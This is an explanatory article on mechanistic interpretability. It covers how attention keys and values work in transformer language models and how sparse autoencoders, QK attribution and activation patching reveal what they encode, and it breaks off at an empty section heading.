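# What attention keys and values store in transformer language models, and what sparse autoencoders show about it

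## What do keys and values do in an attention head?

Nearly all current large language models are transformers, a type of neural network. Their characteristic operation, attention, carries information from one word of a text to another. Each attention head in the model computes a key and a value for every word it processes. The key determines how strongly later words draw on that word, and the value is what they obtain from it. Both are vectors, lists of typically 64 to 256 numbers, and the network's design does not fix what those numbers mean. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out the computations inside trained networks, have developed ways to find out, including the sparse autoencoder, which breaks a vector into a few components that a person may be able to recognise.

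### Tokens, layers and heads

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a learned vector, the embedding. Each layer then updates the vector at every token position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. It is the sum of the embedding and everything the layers have added so far. Each part of a layer reads from the residual stream through a linear projection and adds a result back, while the stream itself does no computing. That result stays in the stream unless a later part cancels it.

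A typical layer has an attention block followed by a feed-forward block. The feed-forward block works on each position separately, so only attention moves information between positions. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

An attention block contains several heads, which run in parallel, each with its own learned matrices. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation, with a residual stream of 512 dimensions and eight heads of 64 dimensions per block. In the paper's description, the block joins the head outputs end to end and multiplies the result by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that this is the same as giving each head its own output matrix and adding up the results, so it makes sense to study a single head on its own.

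### The calculation inside one head

Let $x_i$ be the residual stream at position $i$. The head multiplies it by three learned matrices to obtain a query, a key and a value:

$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_i = W_K x_i, \qquad v_i = W_V x_i$$

The head then scores every position $j$ up to and including $i$, turns the scores into weights with the softmax function, and adds up the values in proportion to the weights:

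$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}, \qquad o_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j$$

Here $d$ is the number of dimensions in a key. The weights are positive and sum to one. The output $o_i$ goes into the residual stream at position $i$. The sums stop at $i$ because a model that predicts the next token must not use later tokens.

*Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (Serret, Cortinovis and colleagues, 2026) compares attention to a database lookup, in which a query returns the value stored under the matching key. Attention instead returns a blend of all the values, dominated by the best matches. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ keeps the dot products from growing too large as $d$ increases. If the components of the query and the key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d$,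 and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large products would push the softmax into a region where training barely changes the weights.

For example, suppose $d = 2$, the query is (2, 0), and three tokens have keys (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 0). To keep the arithmetic simple, their values are the single numbers 5, 9 and 1, and there is no output matrix. The dot products are 4, 0 and 2. Dividing by $\sqrt{2}$ gives scores of 2.83, 0 and 1.41, which the softmax turns into weights of about 0.77, 0.05 and 0.19. The output is about 4.4, close to the first token's value because that token has most of the weight.

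| Change | Weights on tokens 1, 2 and 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77, 0.05, 0.19 | 4.4 |
| First two keys exchanged | 0.05, 0.77, 0.19 | 7.3 |
| First value raised from 5 to 8 | 0.77, 0.05, 0.19 | 6.7 |
| First key changed from (2, 0) to (2, 5) | 0.77, 0.05, 0.19 | 4.4 |

Swapping two keys changes how much attention the head gives each token but leaves the tokens' values the same. Increasing a value doesn't affect the weights, and it changes the output by the size of the increase times the token's weight, here 3 × 0.77. In the last row, a large change to the key has no effect on the output because the change is at right angles to the query. With a different query, such as (0, 1), the same change would affect the token's score. *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (Laus, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2026) bases a compression method on this asymmetry. Keys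 affect the output only through their alignment with the query, whereas an error in a value enters the output linearly. A key's effect also depends on the other keys, because the weights must sum to one. Adding the same vector to every key changes every score by the same amount, so the weights stay the same.

### QK and OV circuits

Keys and queries appear in the equations only as a product, and so do the value and output matrices. Elhage and colleagues therefore rewrite the head in terms of two combined matrices:

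$$W_{QK} = W_Q^{\top} W_K, \qquad W_{OV} = W_O W_V$$

The QK circuit takes the residual streams of two positions and produces the attention score between them. The OV circuit takes the residual stream of the position being read and produces what the head will add elsewhere. Which positions a head reads from is separate from what it reads there, and this shows in a model that has only attention layers. If we record all the attention weights in one run and freeze them in a second, the output of the second run is a linear function of the tokens, because the softmax was the only non-linear step apart from normalisation.

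The separation of keys and values can cause a head to make predictable errors. In the one-layer models that Elhage and colleagues studied, a head that helps to complete both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Its QK circuit makes both "in" and "at" attend to "keep", and its OV circuit then raises the probability of both "mind" and "bay", so the head cannot match each preposition to its noun.

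Multiplying all of a head's keys by any invertible matrix and its queries by the inverse transpose leaves every attention score unchanged. Similarly, an invertible transformation of the values can be undone in the output matrix. The individual coordinates of a key or value therefore have no privileged meaning, so researchers look for meaningful directions instead.

In a model with several layers, a key can hold information from other tokens. The standard example is the induction head, which Elhage and colleagues found in two-layer models. It continues a sequence that has appeared before, such as when a text contains "Aunt Sally" and later "Aunt" again. A head in the first layer copies information about each token's predecessor into the residual stream, so the stream at "Sally" also contains information about "Aunt". The induction head, in the second layer, uses that information to compute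 its key at "Sally". The query at the second "Aunt" matches this key, and the head predicts "Sally" as the next token. The head therefore uses the key at "Sally" for information about the previous token and the value there for information about the current one. Elhage and colleagues call the dependence of later keys on earlier heads K-composition. Earlier heads can alter later queries and values in the same way.

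### The cache, shared keys and position

A model generates text one token at a time, and the keys and values of earlier tokens do not change as the text grows. Standard implementations therefore store them in the KV cache and compute only the new token's query, key and value at each step. Attention gets all its information about earlier tokens from this cache, which grows with every token.

To save memory, most recent open models use grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one set of keys and values. Serret and colleagues describe it as nearly universal. A layer with 32 query heads of 128 dimensions would store 8,192 numbers per token without sharing, but with eight shared key-value sets it stores 2,048. Each key is then compared with several queries, which may each depend on a different part of it, and several output matrices are applied to the same value.

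The equations so far don't account for word order, so shuffling the earlier tokens would not change the output of a head in the first layer. Vaswani and colleagues solved this by adding a position vector to each embedding. This puts position information in the residual stream, so queries, keys and values can all carry it. Most current models instead use rotary position embedding (RoPE). *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) calls RoPE the predominant method and cites its use in the LLaMA, PaLM and DeepSeek families.

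RoPE divides each query and key into pairs of coordinates and rotates every pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. In the notation of Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, with $R$ for one position's worth of rotation, the dot product becomes

$$(R^i q_i)^{\top}(R^j k_j) = q_i^{\top} R^{\,j-i} k_j$$

After rotation, the dot product of a query and a key depends on their positions only through the distance $j-i$. Each pair of coordinates rotates at its own speed, from 1 radian per token down to roughly 1/10,000. If a query and a key are both (2, 0) before rotation, their dot product at the fastest speed is 4 at the same position, 2.2 one token away and −4.0 three tokens away. At the slowest speed, it is 3.98 a thousand tokens away. Fast pairs can therefore pick out exact distances, while slow pairs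 can match on content almost regardless of distance.

Barbero and colleagues found both uses in Google's Gemma 7B. The model's queries and keys had by far their largest components in the slow pairs, which the researchers suspect carry meaning. A few heads relied on the fast pairs and attended purely by position, for instance always to the previous token. The researchers measured component sizes on ten Shakespeare quotations, and a component's size sets only an upper limit on its effect. Values, which RoPE does not rotate, were not concentrated in the slow pairs, which supports the view that rotation causes the concentration in queries and keys. Common implementations cache keys after rotation, so the same token in the same context has a different cached key at each position.

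### What a vector does and what it encodes

Within one head, keys affect only the weights and values affect only what the head reads. This holds for every standard transformer by construction. Keys can still encode meaning, and they have to when a useful score depends on what a word means. *Attention as Binding* (2025) offers a reading that treats keys as addresses and values as meanings, in which keys can encode roles such as subject or object and values the words that fill them. Gao and Xu (2026), who score queries against values and dispense with keys, write in *Keyless Attention* that the key space of a standard head "carries no direct semantic obligation". This is correct as a statement about the equations, since training rewards a key only for producing useful scores.

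Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, found a case in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku where the keys carried a fairly specific piece of meaning that the model's answer depended on. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model continues with "Sally". The scores of the heads responsible came partly from a component at "Sally" that stands for names in general, and partly from one that stands for names of aunts and uncles. The researchers weakened the aunt-and-uncle component on the key side, inside the QK circuits of roughly 3 to 10 per cent of the model's heads, without changing what those heads read. The model then offered generic aunt names instead of "Sally".

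*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) gives a more controlled measurement, from a head that helps a model close brackets. To predict the right closing bracket, the head has to find the matching opener. RoPE rotates 64 of the 256 coordinates in its keys. The matching opener received the most attention in 17.6 per cent of cases with the intact head, 15.3 per cent with scores from the unrotated coordinates alone, and 0.04 per cent with scores from the rotated coordinates alone. When the experimenters replaced the opener's key with one from another text that had a different type of bracket at the same position, average attention to the opener fell from 0.183 to 0.063 over 6,212 pairs. Since the position was the same, the fall must come from the key's content. The test covers only one head on artificial bracket strings, and even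 the intact head usually attended most to some other token, but the result rules out the idea that this head's keys only mark position.

Values can carry position. OpenAI's GPT-2 adds a learned position vector to the residual stream, and the value matrix can pass it on. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, studied how the outputs of five early heads in GPT-2 small varied when the reading token was the same word. From that variation they could predict the word's absolute position with an R² of about 0.67, where 1 would be perfect. They note that RoPE keeps absolute position out of the values in Gemma-2. This applies to the direct route, and an earlier layer could still compute something about order and write it into the residual stream. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language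 Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, report something close to this in models that use RoPE, where attention can fetch a marker of whether an item came first or second in a story.

A vector's role in attention somewhat affects what information it holds. *LLM-based Embeddings* (2026) compares sentence representations built by combining the queries, keys or values of a language model's tokens. Values gave the best average performance, and queries and keys did poorly at retrieving related texts. The comparison covers only one use of these vectors, and a key may hold information that is blurred when tokens are combined this way. Claims such as "keys are sparse and values are dense" also have to be tested by experiment, because the attention equations neither imply nor exclude them.

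### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

A vector's content is hard to read because its coordinates probably don't each stand for one thing. Elhage and colleagues observe that by layer 25 of a 50-layer transformer, the earlier layers contain about 100 feed-forward neurons for every dimension of the residual stream, and all of these neurons share the stream as their channel to later layers. In the proposed solution, called superposition, the model represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap.

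Three features can share a plane if their directions lie 120 degrees apart. When one feature is active with strength 3, the reading along its direction is 3, and the readings along the other two are −1.5. Setting negative readings to zero recovers the feature exactly. When two features are active with strength 1, the reading along each of their directions is 0.5, so the readings identify the right pair but underestimate both strengths. When all three are equally active, they cancel out and every reading is zero. Superposition works as long as few features are active at a time.

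A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to undo this packing. Researchers train it on a large collection of vectors from one place in a model. For an input vector $x$ it computes

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f + b_{dec}$$

and training adjusts the matrices to minimise

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first equation is the encoder. It produces the sparse code $f$, which has many more entries than $x$, and the ReLU function sets negative entries to zero. The decoder rebuilds the input as a sum of learned directions, one for each active entry. In the loss, the first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises activity in $f$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second relative to the first. A top-K SAE drops the second term and keeps only the K largest entries for each vector. Each entry, together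 with its decoder direction, is a feature. Researchers interpret a feature by collecting the texts on which it is most active and labelling it with what they have in common, such as "name of an aunt or uncle".

Each feature's label is a human judgement, and an SAE never reconstructs its input perfectly. Kamath and colleagues trained their SAEs on the residual stream and keep the reconstruction error as a separate term. They write the residual streams at the query and key positions as sums of features plus this error, then multiply them through $W_{QK}$. The attention score is then a sum of contributions, one for each pair of a query-side and a key-side feature, plus terms for biases and errors.

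Engineers use similar decompositions to save memory. *FAD-KV* (2026) describes a cache that represents each key or value as a sparse combination of learned dictionary entries and stores only their indices and coefficients. The terms "keys" and "values" can also refer to weights of the feed-forward block, which are unrelated to the keys and values in attention heads. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses the terms in this second sense and treats the feed-forward block as a ready-made SAE, with an encoder, a sparse code and a decoder.

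### Activation patching

An SAE feature shows that a vector contains some information, but not that the model uses it. Researchers usually test whether the model uses it with activation patching. They run the model on two inputs, then rerun the first with one internal vector replaced by the corresponding vector from the second. If the answer changes, it depends on something in the replaced vector. The key replacement in the bracket experiment was also activation patching, but it measured the effect on attention rather than on the final answer.

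Prakash and colleagues applied the method to Llama-3-70B-Instruct, using short stories in which two characters fill containers with different drinks. In one example, the correct answer is "coffee" for the first story and "tea" for the second. The researchers copied the residual stream at the last token from the second run into the first. When they did this beyond layer 56, the answer became "tea", as it would if the vector already held the drink itself. Between layers 34 and 52, it became "beer", which was the correct answer to neither story. Beer was the other drink in the first story, and its position there matched the position of "tea" in the second. At those layers, the vector evidently held a reference to an item by its order, and the model had not yet looked up the item. The model computes queries, keys and values from the residual stream, so patching it does not separate the contribution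 of keys from that of values.

A patch with little effect is harder to interpret. Kamath and colleagues had to alter many heads at once to change the answer about Aunt Sally, and they suspect that when one head stops attending to a token, a head in a later layer starts to. When they froze the attention patterns of all other heads, they had to alter fewer than half as many.

The roles of keys and values are also harder to separate in a model with several layers, because changing the keys in one layer can change the values in later ones. In the worked example, exchanging two keys moved the head's output from 4.4 to 7.3. That output is added to the residual stream, from which the next layer computes its own queries, keys and values. If a value matrix there doubled the number, the value would go from about 8.9 to about 14.6, even though only keys had been exchanged. An experimenter who replaces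 keys in one layer can let the later layers recompute, which measures everything that follows from the change, including its effects through later values. Holding the later keys and values at their recorded levels removes those effects.

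## How can a sparse autoencoder be applied to keys and values?

Researchers can train a sparse autoencoder directly on keys and values, or train one elsewhere in the model and trace its features through an attention head's weight matrices. Training directly on the vectors is simpler and suits values fairly well. However, an accurate reconstruction of a key does not guarantee accurate attention, because a key affects attention only through its dot products with queries.

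### Training on the vectors themselves

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Address Book*, trained top-K SAEs on the keys and values of several open models, including Yi-6B and Mistral-7B. A key in these models has 128 dimensions. For a key $k$ the SAE computes

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{enc}(k - b_{dec}) + b_{enc}\big), \qquad f = \mathrm{TopK}(z), \qquad \hat{k} = W_{dec}\,f + b_{dec}$$

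and training minimises the squared error $\lVert k - \hat{k} \rVert^2$. The encoder turns the 128 numbers into 4,096 candidate activations, and the top-K step selects among them. With K = 2, for instance, candidate activations of 0.9, 3.1, 0 and 1.7 would become 0, 3.1, 0 and 1.7. The researchers used K = 32 and trained for 30,000 steps on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Their key SAEs covered an early, a middle and a late layer.

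They avoided the standard SAE loss because its L1 penalty, which penalizes each active feature in proportion to its size, makes the SAE underestimate features. Suppose a key consists of one feature of strength $a$ along a direction of length 1, and the SAE estimates that strength as $f$. The standard loss is then $(a - f)^2 + \lambda f$, which is smallest at $f = a - \lambda/2$, so the estimate is too low by $\lambda/2$. This does little harm if the aim is only to find which features are active, but in attention the length of a key affects its score. In the earlier example, the query (2, 0) gives the keys (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 0) weights of 0.77, 0.05 and 0.19. If each key is a single feature and $\lambda = 1$, every key becomes shorter by 0.5 and the weights become 0.73, 0.09 and 0.18, which nearly doubles the weight on the worst match, (0, 2).

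Ma and colleagues give two further reasons for the top-K design, and both are weaker. First, they want to store a fixed number of features per vector, and a top-K SAE trains under that limit. But they trained with K = 32 and recommend keeping only 8 features for most vectors, so their own SAEs also run under a limit they were not trained for. Second, they say the top-K step prevents dead features, which are dictionary entries that never activate. Keeping K entries active for each key does not ensure this, since the same few hundred entries could be selected every time.

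Top-K reconstructions can also be too short. When $\hat{k}$ is the closest approximation to the key that the kept features can form, its length is the key's length times the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. At a cosine of 0.8, the reconstructed key is 20 per cent shorter than the original.

RoPE complicates the method further because a dictionary trained on rotated keys has to represent the same content at every rotation. Training on keys before rotation avoids this, but the head must still rotate the SAE's reconstructions before comparing them with queries. Ma and colleagues do not specify whether they used keys from before or after rotation.

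An SAE of this kind gives candidate features for each vector and measures how many are needed to reconstruct it, but it does not show which of a key's features any query responds to. *S$^3$-Attention* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also encodes the queries, using the SAE trained on keys. The system records the positions at which each key feature is active. Given a question, it retrieves the passages whose keys share features with the question's queries, giving more weight to rare features.

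The retrieved text contained the answer in 78.0 per cent of cases, compared with 77.0 per cent for BM25, a standard keyword search, and 84.0 per cent for the two methods combined. Shared features therefore carry information about relevance, but on this measure they do only slightly better than shared words. The gain from combining the methods means that they find partly different passages. The researchers acknowledge that queries and keys have different statistics, so a dictionary fitted to keys may describe queries badly.

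### Why an accurate key need not give accurate attention

If an SAE reconstructs the key $k_j$ with an error $e_j$, the score changes by $q_i \cdot e_j / \sqrt{d}$. This change depends on both the query and the error, while the squared error depends only on the length of $e_j$. In the table below, the query is still (2, 0), the three values are 5, 9 and 1, and only the third key has a reconstruction error.

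| Reconstruction of the third key | Squared error | Weights on tokens 1, 2 and 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), exact | 0 | 0.77, 0.05, 0.19 | 4.4 |
| (1, 1), error at right angles to the query | 1 | 0.77, 0.05, 0.19 | 4.4 |
| (2, 0), error along the query | 1 | 0.49, 0.03, 0.49 | 3.2 |

The reconstructions in the last two rows have the same loss for an SAE trained on squared error, but one leaves attention unchanged while the other gives the third token as much attention as the first. The first of these errors is harmless only for queries along the first axis, so under grouped-query attention it may still affect another head that shares the key.

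Averaged over many queries, the squared change in the score is proportional to $e^{\top} C e$, where $C$ is the average of $q q^{\top}$. Plain squared error agrees with this measure only if the queries are spread evenly in all directions. *KQ-SVD* (2025) uses the query-weighted measure to compress the cache. Given a sample of queries $Q$, it looks for keys $\tilde{K}$ that lie in a limited number of directions and minimise

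$$\lVert QK^{\top} - Q\tilde{K}^{\top} \rVert^2$$

The method contains no SAE, but the same objective could train one.

Squared error also depends on a choice of coordinates that doesn't affect what the head computes. If we double one coordinate of every key and halve the same coordinate of every query, the attention scores don't change, but an error in that key coordinate counts four times as much in the loss. With RoPE, we would have to scale both coordinates of a rotated pair equally. An SAE trained on the rescaled keys could therefore learn different features. Rescaling can also change which features a query and a key share, which matters if we reuse a key dictionary for queries.

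Attention can be accurate even when the scores are not exact. A token whose score is 10 below the highest receives at most 0.005 per cent of the attention, and an error of 2 in its score raises that to at most about 0.03 per cent. An error common to all keys cancels in the softmax. The *KQ-SVD* objective penalises both kinds of error. *Don't be so Stief!* (2026) calls key and value reconstruction error only an indirect proxy for what attention and later layers do, and its compression method instead minimises the error in the whole layer's output.

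Values avoid most of this difficulty because their errors affect the output linearly. If the values have errors $e_j$, the head's output changes by $W_O \sum_j a_{ij} e_j$. Before multiplication by $W_O$, this change is no larger than the largest single error, because the attention weights sum to one. The change still depends on how much attention each token receives.

*Attention-Weighted Value Projection for KV-Cache Compression* (Salfati, 2026) derives the best compression under this measure. If the rows of a matrix $V$ are the values and the attention weights $\alpha$ are fixed, the best $r$ directions to keep are the top $r$ eigenvectors of $V^{\top}\alpha^{\top}\alpha V$, and the error is the sum of the discarded eigenvalues. Plain reconstruction uses $V^{\top}V$ instead, which gives full weight even to tokens that no later token attends to. An ordinary SAE trained on values also ignores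 the attention weights.

### Training on the attention pattern

Bilinear sparse dictionary learning, a method from early 2024, replaces the reconstruction target with the attention weights. It is called bilinear because the attention score is linear in the query and linear in the key. Two transcoders read the normalised residual stream, each using a small number of active features. One produces the keys for every head in the layer, and the other produces the queries. Training compares the resulting attention weights with the model's own using the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Two auxiliary terms keep the outputs close to the true keys and queries. Without them, the transcoders could learn any rotated version of the keys and queries that gives the same scores.

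The second step finds out which query features matter to which key features. Let $u^Q_{m,h}$ be the vector that query feature $m$ contributes to the query of head $h$, and $u^K_{n,h}$ the vector that key feature $n$ contributes to the key. Leaving out the biases, the method computes the score between positions $i$ and $j$ as

$$\hat{s}^{\,h}_{ij} = \sum_{m,n} f^Q_m(x_i)\;\big(u^Q_{m,h} \cdot u^K_{n,h}\big)\,M^h_{mn}\; f^K_n(x_j)$$

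Every entry of the mask $M$ starts at one. Training then pushes as many entries as possible to zero while keeping the attention weights close to the originals.

The developers tested the method on layers 2, 6 and 10 of GPT-2 small, with 2,400 features in each dictionary. Between 14 and 20 features were active per token on each of the key and query sides. When they replaced the original attention pattern with the reconstructed one, the model recovered almost all of the performance it lost when they removed the pattern altogether, although removing it did fairly little damage. In a brief comparison without careful tuning, they also trained dictionaries to reconstruct the keys and queries directly. These needed about 16,000 features to reproduce the attention pattern comparably well, which suggests that much of the variation in keys and queries is irrelevant to attention.

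The mask removed over 99.9 per cent of about 69 million combinations of query feature, key feature and head, leaving 25,000 to 51,000 per layer. This percentage overstates how selective the mask was, because 80 to 95 per cent of the features in both dictionaries were dead, and a pair that includes a dead feature contributes nothing. That leaves only about 170,000 to 2.8 million combinations with two live features, of which the mask kept somewhere between 1 and 30 per cent. The many dead features may mean that attention uses few distinctions, or that the training was poor, as the developers concede.

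Some of the surviving pairs matched earlier findings. Previous research had identified two heads in layer 10, one that copies names and one that suppresses copying. For both heads, the most active pair included a key feature for names. Several query features paired with this key feature, each in a different context, such as after a title that should come before a name. On average, the query and key features were active on more tokens than the features of residual-stream SAEs. One query feature that was active very often was paired with a key feature for the marker at the beginning of a text. Heads often attend to that marker when no other token is useful, and this query feature may cause them to do so.

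The same design now covers every layer of GPT-2. As part of an attempt to replace the whole model with sparse components, nuppal (2026), in *Tracing Feature Circuits*, trained separate query and key transcoders at each layer, along with others for the values and the feed-forward blocks. The reconstructed key for head $h$ and the score are

$$\hat{k}_{j,h} = b^K_h + \sum_n f^K_n(x_j)\,u^K_{n,h}, \qquad \hat{s}^{\,h}_{ij} = \frac{\hat{q}_{i,h} \cdot \hat{k}_{j,h}}{8}$$

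The 8 is the square root of the 64 dimensions in a GPT-2 head. All heads in a layer share one set of key features, but each feature contributes a different vector to each head, so a feature can attract attention in one head and have no effect in another. About 10 to 20 features are active per token, with fewer in the early layers.

A transcoder trained on attention finds the information that affects where heads attend. It ignores, by design, anything in a key that no query uses, so finding few features does not mean that the key holds little information. An SAE trained on the key itself has the opposite problem, because it learns features for content that may never affect an attention score.

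### Expanding the score into feature pairs

QK attribution, the method of Kamath and colleagues, needs no training on keys or queries. In symbols, the residual-stream SAE behind it writes the vector at each position as

$$x_i = \sum_m f_m(x_i)\,u_m + b + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $u_m$ is the decoder direction of feature $m$, $b$ is the decoder bias and $\varepsilon_i$ is whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. The score satisfies $\sqrt{d}\,s_{ij} = x_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_j$. Substituting the sum on both sides and multiplying out gives

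$$\begin{aligned}
\sqrt{d}\,s_{ij} ={}& \sum_{m,n} f_m(x_i)\,f_n(x_j)\;u_m^{\top} W_{QK}\,u_n \\
&+ \sum_m f_m(x_i)\;u_m^{\top} W_{QK}\,(b + \varepsilon_j) \\
&+ \sum_n f_n(x_j)\;(b + \varepsilon_i)^{\top} W_{QK}\,u_n \\
&+ (b + \varepsilon_i)^{\top} W_{QK}\,(b + \varepsilon_j)
\end{aligned}$$

If a pair of features in the first line has activations of 3 and 2 and $u_m^{\top} W_{QK} u_n$ is 0.4, the pair adds 2.4 to the dot product. The equation is exact even for a poor SAE, because $\varepsilon$ contains whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. A poor SAE produces large error terms, which can't be explained with feature labels.

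In a layer without normalisation or RoPE, the key-side bias adds the same amount to the score of every position $j$, so it cancels in the softmax. The query-side bias does not cancel, and it can raise the score of every token that has a certain key feature, whatever the query-side features are. Kamath and colleagues found that in heads that complete names, the query-side bias interacted with key features for names in general, which gives these heads a baseline tendency to attend to names.

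They also found pairs of query and key features that work independently of one another. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Mary Sue. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt Mary" with "Sue". Query features for "Mary" interacted with key features for "token after 'Mary'", and query features for names of aunts and uncles interacted with key features for the same. Interactions between the two groups, such as "Mary" with the aunt-and-uncle features, were weak, so the key at "Sue" matched the query in at least two separate ways.

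The expansion needs adjusting for real architectures. If a model normalises the residual stream before computing keys, the feature directions must first pass through a linear approximation of that step. With RoPE, $W_{QK}$ becomes $W_Q^{\top} R^{\,j-i} W_K$, so the contribution of a pair of features depends on the distance between the tokens. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) writes GPT-2's residual stream as the features and errors of SAEs on the earlier blocks, plus the model's position vector, which adds terms for position to the expansion.

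QK attribution applies to one head and one pair of positions, so researchers need a way to choose which heads to examine. Kamath and colleagues calculate how much each head contributes to the influence of one feature on another in the next layer. For a source feature $s$ at position $j$ and a target feature $t$ at position $i$, the head loading of head $h$ is

$$L_h = f_s\,f_t\,\big(u_t^{\top} W_{OV}^{h}\,u_s\big)\,a^h_{ij}$$

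The term in brackets measures how strongly the head's OV circuit turns the source feature into the target feature, and $a^h_{ij}$ is the attention weight. Suppose the activations are 2 and 3. A head with a bracketed term of 0.5 and an attention weight of 0.8 has a loading of 2.4, while one with a bracketed term of 2 and a weight of 0.1 has a loading of 1.2. The loading includes the attention weight but doesn't explain it. QK attribution explains the attention score from which the weight is computed.

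The formula works only between adjacent layers, so the researchers fitted an SAE to the residual stream at every layer. Over longer spans, the number of routes a signal can take grows exponentially. With 12 heads per layer, a signal crossing five layers can pass through any one head or bypass them all at each layer, which gives 13⁵, or about 371,000, routes. However, influences between adjacent SAEs also pass through a nonlinear feed-forward block, so attributions through it may hold only for the prompt in question.

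Anthropic researchers have since built both calculations into a tool for browsing heads. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) uses it to examine a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that matches rhymes. In one example, the head attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The strongest key-side feature at that line break was "newline after an 'ee' sound", while the strongest value-side feature indicated only that the current token was a newline.

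In another case, the token itself did not explain the attention it received. A head that mostly connects places attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a" in a text about a trip to Zambia. QK attribution identified a Zambia feature on the key side, which an earlier head had written there after attending to the name of a Zambian charity. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced attention to the "a" from 0.87 to 0.08, and replacing it with each of the 51 other African countries gave a median of 0.27. These results support the attribution because attention depended on whether the country matched, but the replacements changed the query rather than the key.

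A high score does not guarantee attention, because the softmax output also depends on the scores at all other positions. QK attribution can list negative contributions at those positions, but Kamath and colleagues still have to search for the important ones by hand. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) defines some feature roles using attention after the softmax, which already takes the other positions' scores into account. It classifies a feature as a "key hub" if, in at least one head, the queries that attend to it most give it more than a set amount of attention on average.

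Explanations of single examples also don't establish a general rule. Luger and colleagues studied a head that joins the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776". Attributions on individual years suggested that the head handled every year from 1000 to 1999. When they tried each of those years in the same prompt, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986.

The results also depend on the SAE's dictionary. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) describes a method for finding query-key features without an SAE or any training. Features that both methods find are less likely to be artifacts of the dictionary.

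### The weighted sum and the value matrix

On the value side, researchers often train the SAE on what the head reads in total, $\sum_j a_{ij} v_j$. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, did this for each head of GPT-2 small. They then traced the features of the sum back to residual-stream features at the tokens the head had read. If $w$ is the encoder direction of an output feature, then apart from biases and errors

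$$w \cdot \sum_j a_{ij} v_j = \sum_j a_{ij} \sum_n f_n(x_j)\;\big(w^{\top} W_V\,u_n\big)$$

The term in brackets is the value score of input feature $n$. Together with the query-key products $u_m^{\top} W_{QK} u_n$, it yields readable rules. For example, one feature in the first layer is active on "then" when "If" occurs earlier in the text. "If" has a value score of 0.139 for this feature, and its strongest query partner is "then". About 100 such rules describe a majority of the features well, but the results are poorer in later layers.

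We can't tell from the sum alone whether a change came from the weights or the values. The equation divides the feature's activation among the tokens, but each token's share is still a weight multiplied by a content term. To turn these products into simple rules, Friedman and colleagues assume that the input features with high value scores also contribute most to attention. They mention a possible exception, an output feature that is active when the previous token is an adjective. The head would then attend to a token because of its position and get the token's meaning from its value.

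Multi-token transcoders and Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa) are two other methods that divide attention layers in a similar way. They learn a sparse replacement for the layer, in which each feature reads one direction from the tokens it attends to and writes one direction to the output. Luger and colleagues point out that this can split one behaviour into many features. For example, a head that copies any token reads and writes in many directions. Neuronpedia, an online platform for exploring features, displays Lorsa features for the model Qwen3-1.7B together with the query and key features that contribute most to their attention.

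Researchers can also multiply feature directions by the model's weights without running the model on any text. For layer 13 of Google's Gemma 2 2B, *attention feature tables in gemma 2 residual streams* takes about 16,000 features from an SAE on the preceding layer and multiplies their directions by the query, key and value matrices. Products of the resulting queries and keys show which features should attend to which, while products of the values with the next SAE's features show what the head should output.

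In one head, most of the largest positive query-key products were between a feature and itself, such as "conditional phrases or questions" in both the query and the key. The value tables were easier to interpret. In another head, a feature for mathematical constants promoted one for mathematical expressions and suppressed one for social equity, which may help the model determine the meaning of "equal". The analysis leaves out RoPE and the feed-forward block, and its author considers many of the automatically generated labels poor.

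Products of weights can also suggest connections that the model never uses. Thousands of feature directions cannot all stay at right angles when a key matrix projects them into a few hundred dimensions, so unrelated features have non-zero products. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) call such connections interference weights when they are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. They note that in Claude 3.5 Haiku, many pairs of connected features were never active together across millions of tokens. QK attribution on real text is less prone to this error because it multiplies each product by both features' activations, so a pair contributes nothing unless both features are active.

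## What do the features found in keys and values represent?

Researchers have found features in keys that represent a token's position, its meaning and the word before it. They have studied values much less, and the few value features they describe are harder to interpret.

### Key features at different depths

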